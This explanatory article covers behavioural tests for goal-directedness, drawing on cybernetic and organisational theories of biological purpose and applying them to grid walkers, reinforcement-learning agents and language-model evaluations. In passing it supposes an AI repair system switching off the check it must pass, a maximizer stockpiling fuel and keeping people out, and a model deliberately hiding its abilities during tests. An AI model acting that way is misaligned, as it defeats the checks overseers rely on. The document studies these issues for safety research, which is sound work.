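# Testing how goal-directed a system is: behavioural measures from theories of biological purpose

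## What the tests measure and where they come from

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised towards some outcome. A bacterium swimming towards sugar and a torpedo homing on a ship both show it, but a roulette wheel does not. Philosophers and biologists have disagreed since Aristotle about what makes a system goal-directed, and some of their twentieth-century answers are concrete enough to use as tests. The tests require only that one can observe and interfere with a system's behaviour, so they apply to AI systems as well as to animals.

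Two AI systems might each repair a company's software whenever an automatic check fails, and for a month their repairs might match. One copies what the engineers in its training records would have done, while the other pursues an outcome, making whatever change gets the check to pass. The company would like a test that tells them apart before the usual repair stops working, because switching off the check may then be the second system's best remaining option. Researchers on AI risk have the same worry on a larger scale. According to the survey *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, goals play a central role in almost all thinking about existential risk from AI. Common scenarios begin with a system that has the wrong goal, and the proposed remedies include teaching it the right one, keeping the goal open to correction, and removing the incentives to form goals at all.

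Watching the two systems for another month will not help if nothing new happens. Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the behaviour a system actually shows is compatible with many goals, or with having none, and he would rather look inside the system than rely on behaviour. What the system would do in other circumstances is more informative. Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*, sees reasons to state the cybernetic theory of goals in terms of such counterfactuals, but finds it hard to do so without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. Testing for goal-directedness is easier than defining it, because the tester only has to create one of these circumstances and record what happens, for example by pushing the system off course, starting it somewhere new, blocking its usual route, or threatening whatever keeps it running.

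### Purpose as the correction of error

The tests that push a system off course or change its start or route come from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines. One of the field's founding papers grew out of Norbert Wiener's war work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was meant to use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

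In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow propose studying any object, living or not, by its output and how that output relates to its input, without examining its inner structure. They call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, by which they mean a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They admit that this is vague and clarify it largely through examples. Designers build a roulette wheel specifically to behave without purpose. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock runs in good order, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how it works, and it can just as well be fired at random. In a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, reaching the target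 is part of how the machine works.

Negative feedback makes this possible. At each moment the mechanism measures the gap between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship, and turns the rudder to shrink it. If the ship moves, the gap reopens and the rudder turns again. "Teleological" is an old word for explanations by purpose, which many scientists distrusted because they seemed to require causes that come after their effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues keep the word but restrict it to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Such behaviour doesn't require a cause in the future, because the present error steers the next movement.

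Feedback does not guarantee that a system reaches its goal. A light-seeking machine that overshoots badly each time it corrects its course will swing wider and wider and miss the light. Some purposeful behaviour also uses no feedback once it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. The paper is not quite consistent here, since it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. It probably means that the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike but not during it.

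Later objections were stronger. Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, which cannot send back any signal because they do not exist. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts this objection. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr agreed that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise, but he thought the essence of such a process was an inner program that starts it and encodes its end. Both objections count against defining goal-directedness by feedback, but they count less against identifying it by the pattern of correction that feedback usually produces. A test can look for that pattern without knowing what produces it. From here on, "the cybernetic account" means goal-directedness as correction towards a state, usually by feedback.

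### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel identified two signs of goal-directed behaviour, which Bedau paraphrases in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external events that threaten to keep it from its goal. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. Nagel's standard example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, which restores the level.

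A perturbation is a disturbance, from inside or outside a system, that moves it off its course towards a goal. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal afterwards. Lee and McShea give the example of a homing torpedo that follows the noise of a passing pod of whales and turns back towards the ship when the whales have gone. A student who stops to greet a friend and then walks on to her lecture is also persistent in this sense. The new course can differ from the old one. The torpedo heads for the ship from wherever it now is, without first returning to the place where the whales distracted it.

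Nagel's plasticity covers two abilities that call for different experiments. Plasticity of starts is the ability to reach the goal from many starting points. The torpedo, for example, can find the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. Plasticity of means is the ability to reach the goal by a different route or method when the usual one is blocked. Lee and McShea define plasticity by starts alone. The marine biologist E. S. Russell lists both among the marks of goal-directed activity in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a 1945 chapter republished in 2018. One of his examples of varied means is the dung beetle, which normally pushes its ball with its long hind legs. Without them, it manages with its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses its middle legs too, it still tries, using the stumps and the end of its abdomen. But a beetle that has lost only its front legs is helpless,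 because no other part of its body can replace their thrust. Even an animal with considerable plasticity of means has limits, which depend on its body as much as on the goal.

Neither sign is proof of a goal, since a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl shows both.

### Activity that keeps a system in being

The test that threatens a system's upkeep comes from a different tradition. In 1790 Immanuel Kant described an organism as a natural purpose, a thing whose parts are both cause and effect of one another's form. His example was a tree, which produces other trees, builds itself up by growing, and has parts that depend on one another to survive. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* traces the idea from Kant to the present. Kant did not think that natural science could explain such purposes, and he treated them as a guide for research. Physiologists and psychologists later looked for the mechanism.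 In the nineteenth century Claude Bernard described an internal environment that the parts of an organism jointly keep stable. In the twentieth Jean Piaget described a circular network of processes that continually rebuilds its own components. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, develop this line into the organisational account, which holds that a system has goals of its own because its activity helps to maintain the conditions of its existence. The heart's contractions, for example, drive the circulation, which maintains the organism, which in turn maintains the heart. The basic goal of such a system is its own continuation, and Mossio and Bich ground this goal in closure of constraints, a network in which each part depends on others for its production or upkeep.

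The torpedo is a model case of purpose on the cybernetic account, but on the organisational account its purpose is extrinsic, like that of a knife, which gets its function from its maker or user according to Nahas (2025) in *Organisms as Agents*. Hans Jonas, a philosopher and early critic of cybernetics, distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) applies this distinction to feedback mechanisms, which by themselves only serve a purpose. Cybernetics has no way to mark the difference, because it identifies a regulating mechanism's goal with the range in which the mechanism keeps some variable. Mossio and Bich object that this definition is the same whether a designer chose the range or the system's survival depends on it. A torpedo's survival does not depend on reaching its goal, since it destroys itself when it does.

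The disagreement is useful to a tester because it means that neither kind of test can replace the other. In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs draw a similar distinction between current theories of the organism that start from how a system is put together and those that start from how it behaves towards its surroundings. An AI system could be very good at correcting its course yet do nothing to maintain itself. Its high score for persistence would not be evidence that it has goals in the organisational sense, and its low score for self-maintenance would not count against its persistence.

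### Why the tests give degrees

Most twentieth-century philosophers who wrote about goal-directedness treated it as a yes-or-no question. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they already knew which things were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases. They judged definitions by how well they fitted that list. Decades of this work produced no agreed set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Lee and McShea suggest postponing the search for a definition and measuring goal-directedness instead, and they have good reasons for expecting it to come in degrees.

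One reason to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree is that a random walker would pass a test of only whether a system can reach the goal from various starting points. On an unbounded line or flat grid, a walker that moves entirely at random will eventually reach any given point with probability one, though the average wait is infinite. It differs from a bacterium in how long its path is for a given starting distance, which is a difference of degree. Another reason is that the same searcher with the same goal can be more goal-directed in one place than in another. When Lee and McShea had a person search for a hidden heat source by touch, the person's persistence was higher where the warmth was detectable than further out.

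Rosenblueth and colleagues had already sketched a different kind of scale, which ranks behaviour by how much it predicts. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow takes prediction of a still higher order. The scale measures how sophisticated the steering is, and a system low on it may still be very persistent.

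The organisational account gives weaker support to the idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Bich concedes that its original form "takes a yes or no approach", in which a system either is alive and so achieves its goal, or is not. His revision adds regulation, in which some parts of a system switch others on or off in response to conditions inside and outside it. A cell, for example, makes the energy carrier ATP from glucose only when ATP runs low. A regulated system can maintain itself in several ways and shift between them. It can also respond to a threat, or make a mistake and correct it. Bich does not turn this into a scale, but a tester could do so by counting the kinds of threat a system responds to, or the ways it can respond to them.

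### Imitators, maximizers and homeostats

A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that gives a system's action in each situation. An imitator does what its demonstrator, the system it was trained to copy, did or would do. A maximizer picks the available action that yields the most of some quantity. A homeostat, such as a thermostat, keeps a quantity near a set value and stops acting once the quantity reaches it.

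The standard cases in the older literature are mostly homeostats. A torpedo works to bring its steering error to zero, and the kidneys and muscles hold the blood at 90 per cent water. The first mark on Russell's list is that action ceases when the goal is reached. A beetle on its back struggles until it has righted itself, and it also stops if someone gives it an object to cling to, because it no longer needs the effort. A maximizer may have no such stopping point. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler off at that temperature and does nothing more until the room cools. A system that maximized the number of hours the room spent at 20 degrees would have reason to stockpile fuel and keep people from opening the windows. Tests developed around homeostats may therefore fail to distinguish them from maximizers, although the difference matters greatly for AI safety.

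Another difficulty is that a system that imitates a goal-directed demonstrator well enough will also tend towards the demonstrator's goal. How much of the demonstrator's goal-directedness the imitator acquires depends on exactly what it copies.

### Five walkers on a grid

In a simple example, a walker moves on an unbounded grid of squares with whole-number coordinates (x, y), going one square north, south, east or west at each step. The goal is at (0,0), and a run ends when the walker gets there. The shortest route from (x, y) takes |x| + |y| steps. Observers recorded the demonstrator only starting at (10,0) and walking straight west, so the record consists of ten moves, one on each square from (10,0) to (1,0).

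Lee and McShea also used a grid for their heat-seeking experiment, a metal plate marked out 17 by 9. Some moves are impossible at the plate's edges, which changes a walker's odds of moving towards the goal by chance, so they had to correct for this. The unbounded grid does not have this problem.

Five systems walk on it.

| System | On the ten recorded squares | On any other square |
|---|---|---|
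| Random walker | Moves in one of the four directions, each with probability 1/4 | Does the same |
| Replayer | Makes the next move on its list of ten, whatever its position, and halts at the end of the list | Does the same |
| State copier | Moves west, as in the record | Moves at random, like the random walker |
| Rule copier | Moves west, as the demonstrator did | Does what the demonstrator would do there |
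| Maximizer | Moves west, the first step of the shortest route | Plans the shortest route from where it stands and takes the first step |

The random walker has no goal and shows what chance alone achieves. The replayer, the state copier and the rule copier are three grades of imitator. The replayer gets no information from the grid after it starts, much like the snake in mid-strike. The state copier registers its position but can use that information on only ten squares.

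The rule copier has the same rule as the demonstrator, but the record does not settle which rule that was. Ten steps west fit both "go west" and "go to (0,0)". We assume the rule leads to (0,0) from any square, though not always by the shortest route.

The maximizer has a map of the grid and replans after every step. It maximises the number of steps saved on the way to the goal. Often several routes tie for shortest, and the maximizer picks one at random. From (6,4), for instance, there are 210 shortest routes, each ten steps long.

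There is only one ten-step route from (10,0). The replayer, the state copier, the rule copier and the maximizer all make the same ten moves when they start there, so watching more runs from that square cannot distinguish them. The random walker would make the same moves about once in a million runs (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Nothing on the grid feeds, repairs or powers a walker, so the example can illustrate persistence and plasticity but not self-maintenance.

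## Before testing: naming the goal, setting baselines and allowing for ability

To score a walker's run, a tester has to name a goal for it, choose what to compare the score with, and decide how much of any shortfall comes from lack of ability. Each of these choices can turn a high score into a low one. For example, a walker that starts at (-3,0) and heads west is going the wrong way if its goal is (0,0), but is doing perfectly if its goal is to go west.

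### Goals that everything achieves

Some goals are useless for testing because nothing can fail to achieve them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, approaches this problem in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* by comparing two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, a search that assumes both sides play as well as they can. The other looks up each move in a table that covers every position. The two play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table program now loses to almost anyone. Shah's intuition is that only the minimax program seems to be trying to win.

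A critic could reply that the table does have a goal, to play the moves it lists, and that it achieves this goal under any rules. Shah thinks this goal is too odd to count. He excludes "follow this particular policy" from the possible goals, along with "pick actions that start with the letter A".

Without an exclusion like this, every system counts as perfectly goal-directed. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* sets out Shah's general argument that if we assign a value of 1 to the exact history a system produces and 0 to every other history, the system maximises value. On the grid, all five walkers, even the random one, follow their own policies perfectly.

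Shah admits that he cannot say in theory where the line falls. The review suggests that it runs roughly between goals about the state of the world and goals about the system's own output, but cautions that this distinction is incomplete. A rough line is enough for a tester. One workable rule is to write the goal down before the run, as a condition that a different system could bring about by different moves. "Be at (0,0)" meets this rule, but "Make the ten moves on the replayer's list" does not, because only those moves would satisfy it. "Go west" is a borderline case, but the tester can restate it as "get as far west as possible", which might require a detour around an obstacle. Before seeing the results, the tester should also decide how detailed the goal should be.

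Shah's example needs one change to serve as a test. Reversing the rules changes both the situation and what counts as winning. A program that searches for three in a row whatever the rules would also start losing, so the test could not distinguish it from the table. A better test would keep the goal fixed and change only the situation, for instance by making one square of the board unusable. A program that searches for three in a row would plan around that square, while the table would sometimes output a move there.

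### Missing and impossible goals

Scheffler's objection to Rosenblueth and colleagues, that the Holy Grail sends no signals to those who seek it, raises a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. A tester can move a ship and see whether the torpedo turns, but cannot move the Grail or measure whether the seeker is getting closer to it. The tester can instead change the seeker's evidence. A forged map that puts the Grail in another country should send the seeker there. Similarly, if a software agent is looking for a bug that doesn't exist, the tester can plant a misleading error message and see whether the agent follows it up. This still tests whether the system corrects its behaviour, but in response to information about the goal rather than to the goal itself.

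A missing object also makes it harder to tell what the goal is. Tugby discusses another of Scheffler's cases, a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat might be after a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with wanting a bird. It would presumably chase a mouse that came out, but it would also go for a bowl of cream, and nobody would conclude that it had been crouching there for cream. Offering a system something attractive is therefore a poor way to find out what it was already doing. A better test changes something that matters to only one of the candidate goals. If someone blocks the hole and the cat walks away, it was probably not waiting for cream.

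Some systems have a goal but always miss it. Tugby uses the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that aims to kill but systematically misses and only wounds. A tester who inferred the goal from the usual outcome would wrongly conclude that the bird aims to wound. In one version of the case, the prey casts unusual shadows that disorientate the bird, so the tester could remove the shadows and see whether the bird then kills. If nothing improves the bird's aim, the tester may still learn something from what it does after wounding its prey, because a bird that strikes again has probably not reached its goal.

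Impossible goals are harder to test for, because no change to the environment will bring success. For centuries people tried to construct, with ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved this impossible. These people were pursuing a goal, but their success rate was zero, the same as chance, so a test that measures only success cannot distinguish them from people who never tried. The tester has to measure effort instead. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes a psychological test that measures how long people keep trying to make words from a set of letters when sometimes no word exists.

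Effort is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than success, particularly in language models. Everitt and colleagues point out that these models sometimes get stuck in a loop and repeat the same output, which would look like determination if we counted attempts.

### Environments that separate rival goals

Before testing, it is worth listing the goals that would explain the behaviour seen so far and finding situations in which they call for different actions. For example, "go west" and "go to (0,0)" fit the demonstrator's recorded moves equally well, but at (0,5) the first calls for a step west and the second for a step south.

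Training often fails to provide such situations, and the system can end up with an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route, but the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall.

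The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds. The agents could still play the game well, but their goal was evidently not to get the coin.

Moving the coin still left at least two possible goals, "go right" and "go to the wall". To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back.

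The training method uses a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come, to teach the part of the system that chooses the moves. Oddly, the trained critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to those values. A behavioural test identifies the goal that best fits what the whole system does, but that goal may not fit every component.

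Sometimes the useful test is one in which the original goal is absent. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). The agent had learned a goal that depended more on colour than on shape, and tests with yellow lines alone could not have shown this.

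These were small networks trained for single games, and the results are only of historical interest for current AI systems. The testing method still applies, and so does a warning about training data. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data may therefore not know which situations are new to the system.

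### Random and optimal baselines

Once the goal and the environment are fixed, the tester needs a baseline to compare the score with. The random baseline is the score that a system moving by chance would get in the same environment, and it can vary greatly from test to test. The random walker almost never gets from (10,0) to (0,0) in ten moves, but from (1,0) it gets there within three moves in 21 out of 64 runs, or about a third. A system that succeeds a third of the time is therefore doing about as well as chance in the three-move test, but far better than chance in the ten-move test.

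A random baseline alone doesn't show how much better the system could have done, since a score well above chance might be close to the best possible or far below it. The usual remedy is to compare the system with an optimal policy. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

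Comparing a system only with an optimal baseline also hides how well it could do by chance. Suppose a system has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, whose heights are drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm. The best pair averages 16.25 cm. A system that picks two blocks blindly averages 15 cm, which is 92 per cent of the best score. On a scale that starts at the chance average, the same system scores zero. It is usually best to report where the system falls between the two baselines.

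"Chance" also needs defining. A CoinRun player that pressed buttons at random would probably die or get stuck early and collect few coins. Any agent that could finish a level would beat it, and so might appear to be pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would run into the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. This keeps the agent's skill and removes only its ability to see the coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than the baseline predicted, so they were not completely indifferent to it, although their main tendency was to go right.

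### Separating inability from lack of pursuit

Neither a random nor an optimal baseline can tell a system that did its best from one that left some of its ability unused. Everitt and colleagues replace the optimal score with the score that the system's own abilities should allow. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. That is narrower than behaviour organised towards an outcome, and it allows a clumsy system to get full marks. Their formula is:

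Goal-directedness = (actual score − chance score) / (score predicted from ability − chance score)

All three scores are averages over many runs. If an agent would score 20 by chance, its abilities predict a score of 80 and it actually scores 50, its goal-directedness is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 30/60 = 0.5. It has achieved half of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow. If another agent also scores 50 but its abilities predict only 50, its goal-directedness is (50 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 1, although it performed no better. A value of zero means that the agent did no better than chance, and a negative value means that it did worse. A value above 1 means that the tester underestimated the agent's ability.

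The score predicted from ability is the difficult one to estimate. The researchers did so by dividing each task into subtasks and testing the model on those separately. All the tasks took place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, 5 to 10 cm tall. The model typed a command, such as one to measure or stack a block, and received a reply. Each measurement contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers told the model that measurements were noisy and that it could repeat them.

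| Task | What the model had to do | Subtasks used to estimate its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Generating, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Choose an arrangement as in Cognitive Effort, then build it | Generating, evaluating and selecting arrangements; building a specified one |
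| Combined | Plan and execute without being given the heights | All five |

Plan and Execute also included disturbances. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and each reply had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

For Information Gathering, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors over many trials. They then ran a simulation that added one of these errors to the true height of each block in a set, chose the two blocks that now looked tallest, and recorded their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions was the score predicted from ability. For the chance score, the simulation stacked two blocks picked at random. This is a stricter baseline than typing random commands, which would often build no tower at all.

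Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the shortfall was too small for the researchers to be certain. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead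 without them and built a suboptimal arrangement.

The goal-directedness scores depended on ability as well as performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built about as well as their subtask results predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the others on the larger task, so their scores were lower.

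Several checks suggest that the score measures something real. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers counted height measurements or made a tower collapse and saw how far each model rebuilt it. Long conversations can degrade a model's performance, which might have explained the results, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its predicted score.

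This method is weakest in assuming that a model does its best on the subtasks. If the model also holds back there, its predicted score will be too low and its measured goal-directedness too high. In the worked example, lowering the prediction from 80 to 60 raises the result from 0.5 to 0.75. A model that deliberately hid its abilities during the subtasks would inflate its result in the same way. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together, or poor planning will look like a failure to pursue the goal. In three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that a first guess at an arrangement might not be the best.

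A low score does not show that a model has no goal, either, because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing one of those goals instead. Testers can again separate the rival explanations, for instance by comparing a version of the task in which extra measurements take time with one in which they don't.

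The scores are out of date, because these models were several generations old by late 2026. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but left them out because those models often made up the environment's replies. The tendency to stop measuring too early may well differ in newer models.

A tester can also allow for ability by holding difficulty constant, which is useful when a task doesn't divide neatly into subtasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language-model agent navigating to a goal on a two-dimensional grid. Its performance varied with the grid's size and the density of obstacles, as one would expect if ability were the limit. Performance stayed steady when the researchers transformed the grid without changing the difficulty, but cues that looked like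 goals but were irrelevant to the task did affect the agent. If a change draws the agent away from the goal without making the route harder, limited ability to find a route is a less likely explanation.

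## Disturbing the system: how to measure persistence

Once a tester has named a goal and a baseline, the simplest way to measure persistence is to push the system off course and count how many of its next moves bring it closer to the goal. Lee and McShea turned this count into a formula and tried it on bacteria and a person. The measure needs extra precautions when the system might only be imitating goal-directed behaviour, because a system that replays recorded moves can get a perfect score without ever reaching the goal.

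### Counting good moves

Suppose that a system makes N moves and that G of them take it closer to the goal. The fraction G/N is a crude measure of persistence, since even a random walker makes some good moves. On a line, for example, half of its moves will be good on average. Call this chance fraction R. A system that makes 60 good moves out of 100 on the line beats chance by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while a perfect system would beat it by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The system has achieved a fifth of the possible improvement, so its persistence is 0.2. In general:

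P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

P is 1 if every move is good and 0 if the system does no better than chance. The formula has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score, but P's upper reference point is a perfect system, so a system with limited ability can score low however strongly it pursues the goal.

R depends on where the system is. From (3,4) on the walkers' grid, two of the four possible moves shorten the route to (0,0), so R is 0.5. From (3,0) only the step west does, so R is 0.25. Edges also affect R. A walker in the corner of a bounded grid has only two moves, and if both bring it closer to the goal, R is 1 and P is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This makes sense, since any system would approach the goal from there. Similarly, a bacterium beside the wall of a petri dish has few places to go except towards the centre, so a tester who ignored the wall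 would give it too much credit for heading towards food there.

A single score for the whole environment can also mislead. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person looking for an open box of pizza in a large field. If the smell carries only ten metres, the person's persistence is zero beyond that distance and may be high within it. An average over all the moves would mostly reflect how long the person wandered before smelling anything. The remedy is to divide the field into ring-shaped bands around the goal and calculate P for each band from the average R of the moves in it.

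The formula counts only the direction of each move, so a system that zigzags towards its goal in tiny steps can score close to 1 and still take a very long route. The plasticity measure covers the length of the route.

### A bacterium and a fingertip

The bacteria were *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with a chemical that attracts them concentrated at one end. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising, so it tends to move toward the chemical without having to aim. In recordings of these movements, Lee and McShea dropped tracks shorter than two seconds and noted every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the channel. They ignored sideways movement, so R was 0.5. They divided the channel, which was 1,022 units long on their scale, into ten bands of 100 units and a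 short one at the end.

In most of the bands P was about 0.04, which means that only 52 per cent of the moves were good. This bias is too small to see in a single track, but each of these bands contained more than 23,000 moves. It is still enough for a bacterium to climb a gradient if it keeps moving, since it gains about four moves of ground per hundred. The two end bands had scores of about 0 and 0.16, probably because the filtering was more likely to lose tracks that ran off the edge of the recording.

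In the heat-seeking experiment, the person felt for the hidden source with one finger, always starting at the centre of the plate and moving along the grid lines. The researchers waited for the plate's temperature to settle before each of the 40 runs. They used bands one grid unit (about 2.5 cm) wide. P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 units and was highest in the three bands nearest the source. On average, the person first reported feeling warmth 3.92 units from the source.

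Further out, the person couldn't feel the heat but still beat chance. Lee and McShea think this is because the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to head for unexplored areas, whereas the random walker used as the baseline for R has no such preference. Methodical search can therefore look like persistence when the baseline is random. Small samples can also mislead, as in the most distant band, where the perfect score of 1 was based on two moves.

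Neither experiment deliberately disturbed the system. Lee and McShea argue that the disturbance itself does not matter, so persistence is the tendency to move towards the goal from any point. This is reasonable for *E. coli*, whose own tumbles keep knocking it off course. But it assumes that the system responds in much the same way wherever it is, which may not be true of an imitator. On the undisturbed route from (10,0), every walker except the random one has a persistence of 1, so the tester has to put the walkers somewhere else.

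### Pushing the walkers

Suppose the tester waits until each walker reaches (5,0), halfway along the recorded route, and then moves it to another square.

| Pushed to | Replayer | State copier | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,−5) | P = 1; halts at (0,−5) | Moves at random, so P is about 0 | P = 1; arrives in 10 moves |
| (8,0) | P = 1; halts at (3,0) | P = 1; arrives in 8 moves | P = 1; arrives in 8 moves |
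| (−5,0) | P = −0.33; halts at (−10,0) | Moves at random, so P is about 0 | P = 1; arrives in 5 moves |

The replayer has five moves west left on its list. From (5,−5) each move happens to shorten the route, so it scores (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, although it then halts five squares from the goal. From (8,0) it also scores 1 and halts three squares short. Going west takes it away from the goal only when it starts from (−5,0), where it scores (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = −0.33. Lee and McShea would read a negative score as chance variation, but this one would be the same on every run.

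Pooling the three pushes hides the problem again. The replayer makes 10 good moves out of 15 with an average R of 1/3, so its overall persistence is 0.5, which is higher than the person's score at any moderate distance from the heat source.

The tester should therefore record arrival as well as direction. Arrival alone isn't enough, because a push can help the system reach the goal. If the tester pushes the replayer forward to (2,0), it reaches the goal in two moves, mostly because the push moved it closer. So the tester should push in several directions, including past the goal and to the side of the route.

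Testers should also push the system to places it hasn't been. The state copier recovers perfectly from the push to (8,0) because the record covers that square, and a tester who pushed it only to squares on the recorded route could not distinguish it from the maximizer. Off the route it would still reach the goal eventually, like the random walker, so the tester needs a time limit. The shortest route from (5,−5) takes ten moves, and with that limit the state copier reaches the goal from there about once in 250 runs. The rule copier, like the maximizer, eventually recovers wherever it is pushed.

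Robots provide a real counterpart to the replayer. *PRTS* (2026) describes trials in which a person kept moving the objects a robot was handling. When placing a block, a control policy called π0 largely ignored the changes and carried on with the usual phases of the task, and all three disturbances disrupted it. The paper's new policy followed the moving target and started the task again when someone undid the finished work. These runs were selected, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how often each policy recovers.

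Some newer benchmarks include the precautions that the grid suggests. *DiMuRe* (2026) introduces a benchmark that disturbs a robot mid-task, for instance by moving the destination while the robot is carrying an object there. The instruction stays the same, and the score is whether the robot completes the task. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests language-model agents whose software tools break down, and scores recovery separately from final success. An agent can earn credit for recovery by retrying after a temporary fault, finding another route, or giving up on a task that has become impossible. The two scores can together identify an agent that handles every fault sensibly but doesn't finish the task.

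### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent often has no position on a map, so the tester needs another way to tell whether it is getting closer to its goal. Where there is a map, the banded measure carries over fairly directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that the share of an agent's moves on a grid that were optimal fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. Some grids also contained a useless key, which works like the whales that distract the torpedo. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs but reached the goal in 98.9 per cent, so it must have recovered from nearly all of these detours.

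Most work on language models instead measures goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, to instruct the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks. Each quarter the agent could buy and sell, while news stories and emails from stakeholders nudged it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

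The main drift score is the share of available money that an agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If it invests 80 per cent correctly when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Using the agent's own undisturbed behaviour as the baseline makes some allowance for ability. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plain statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling them more forcefully to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift considerably.

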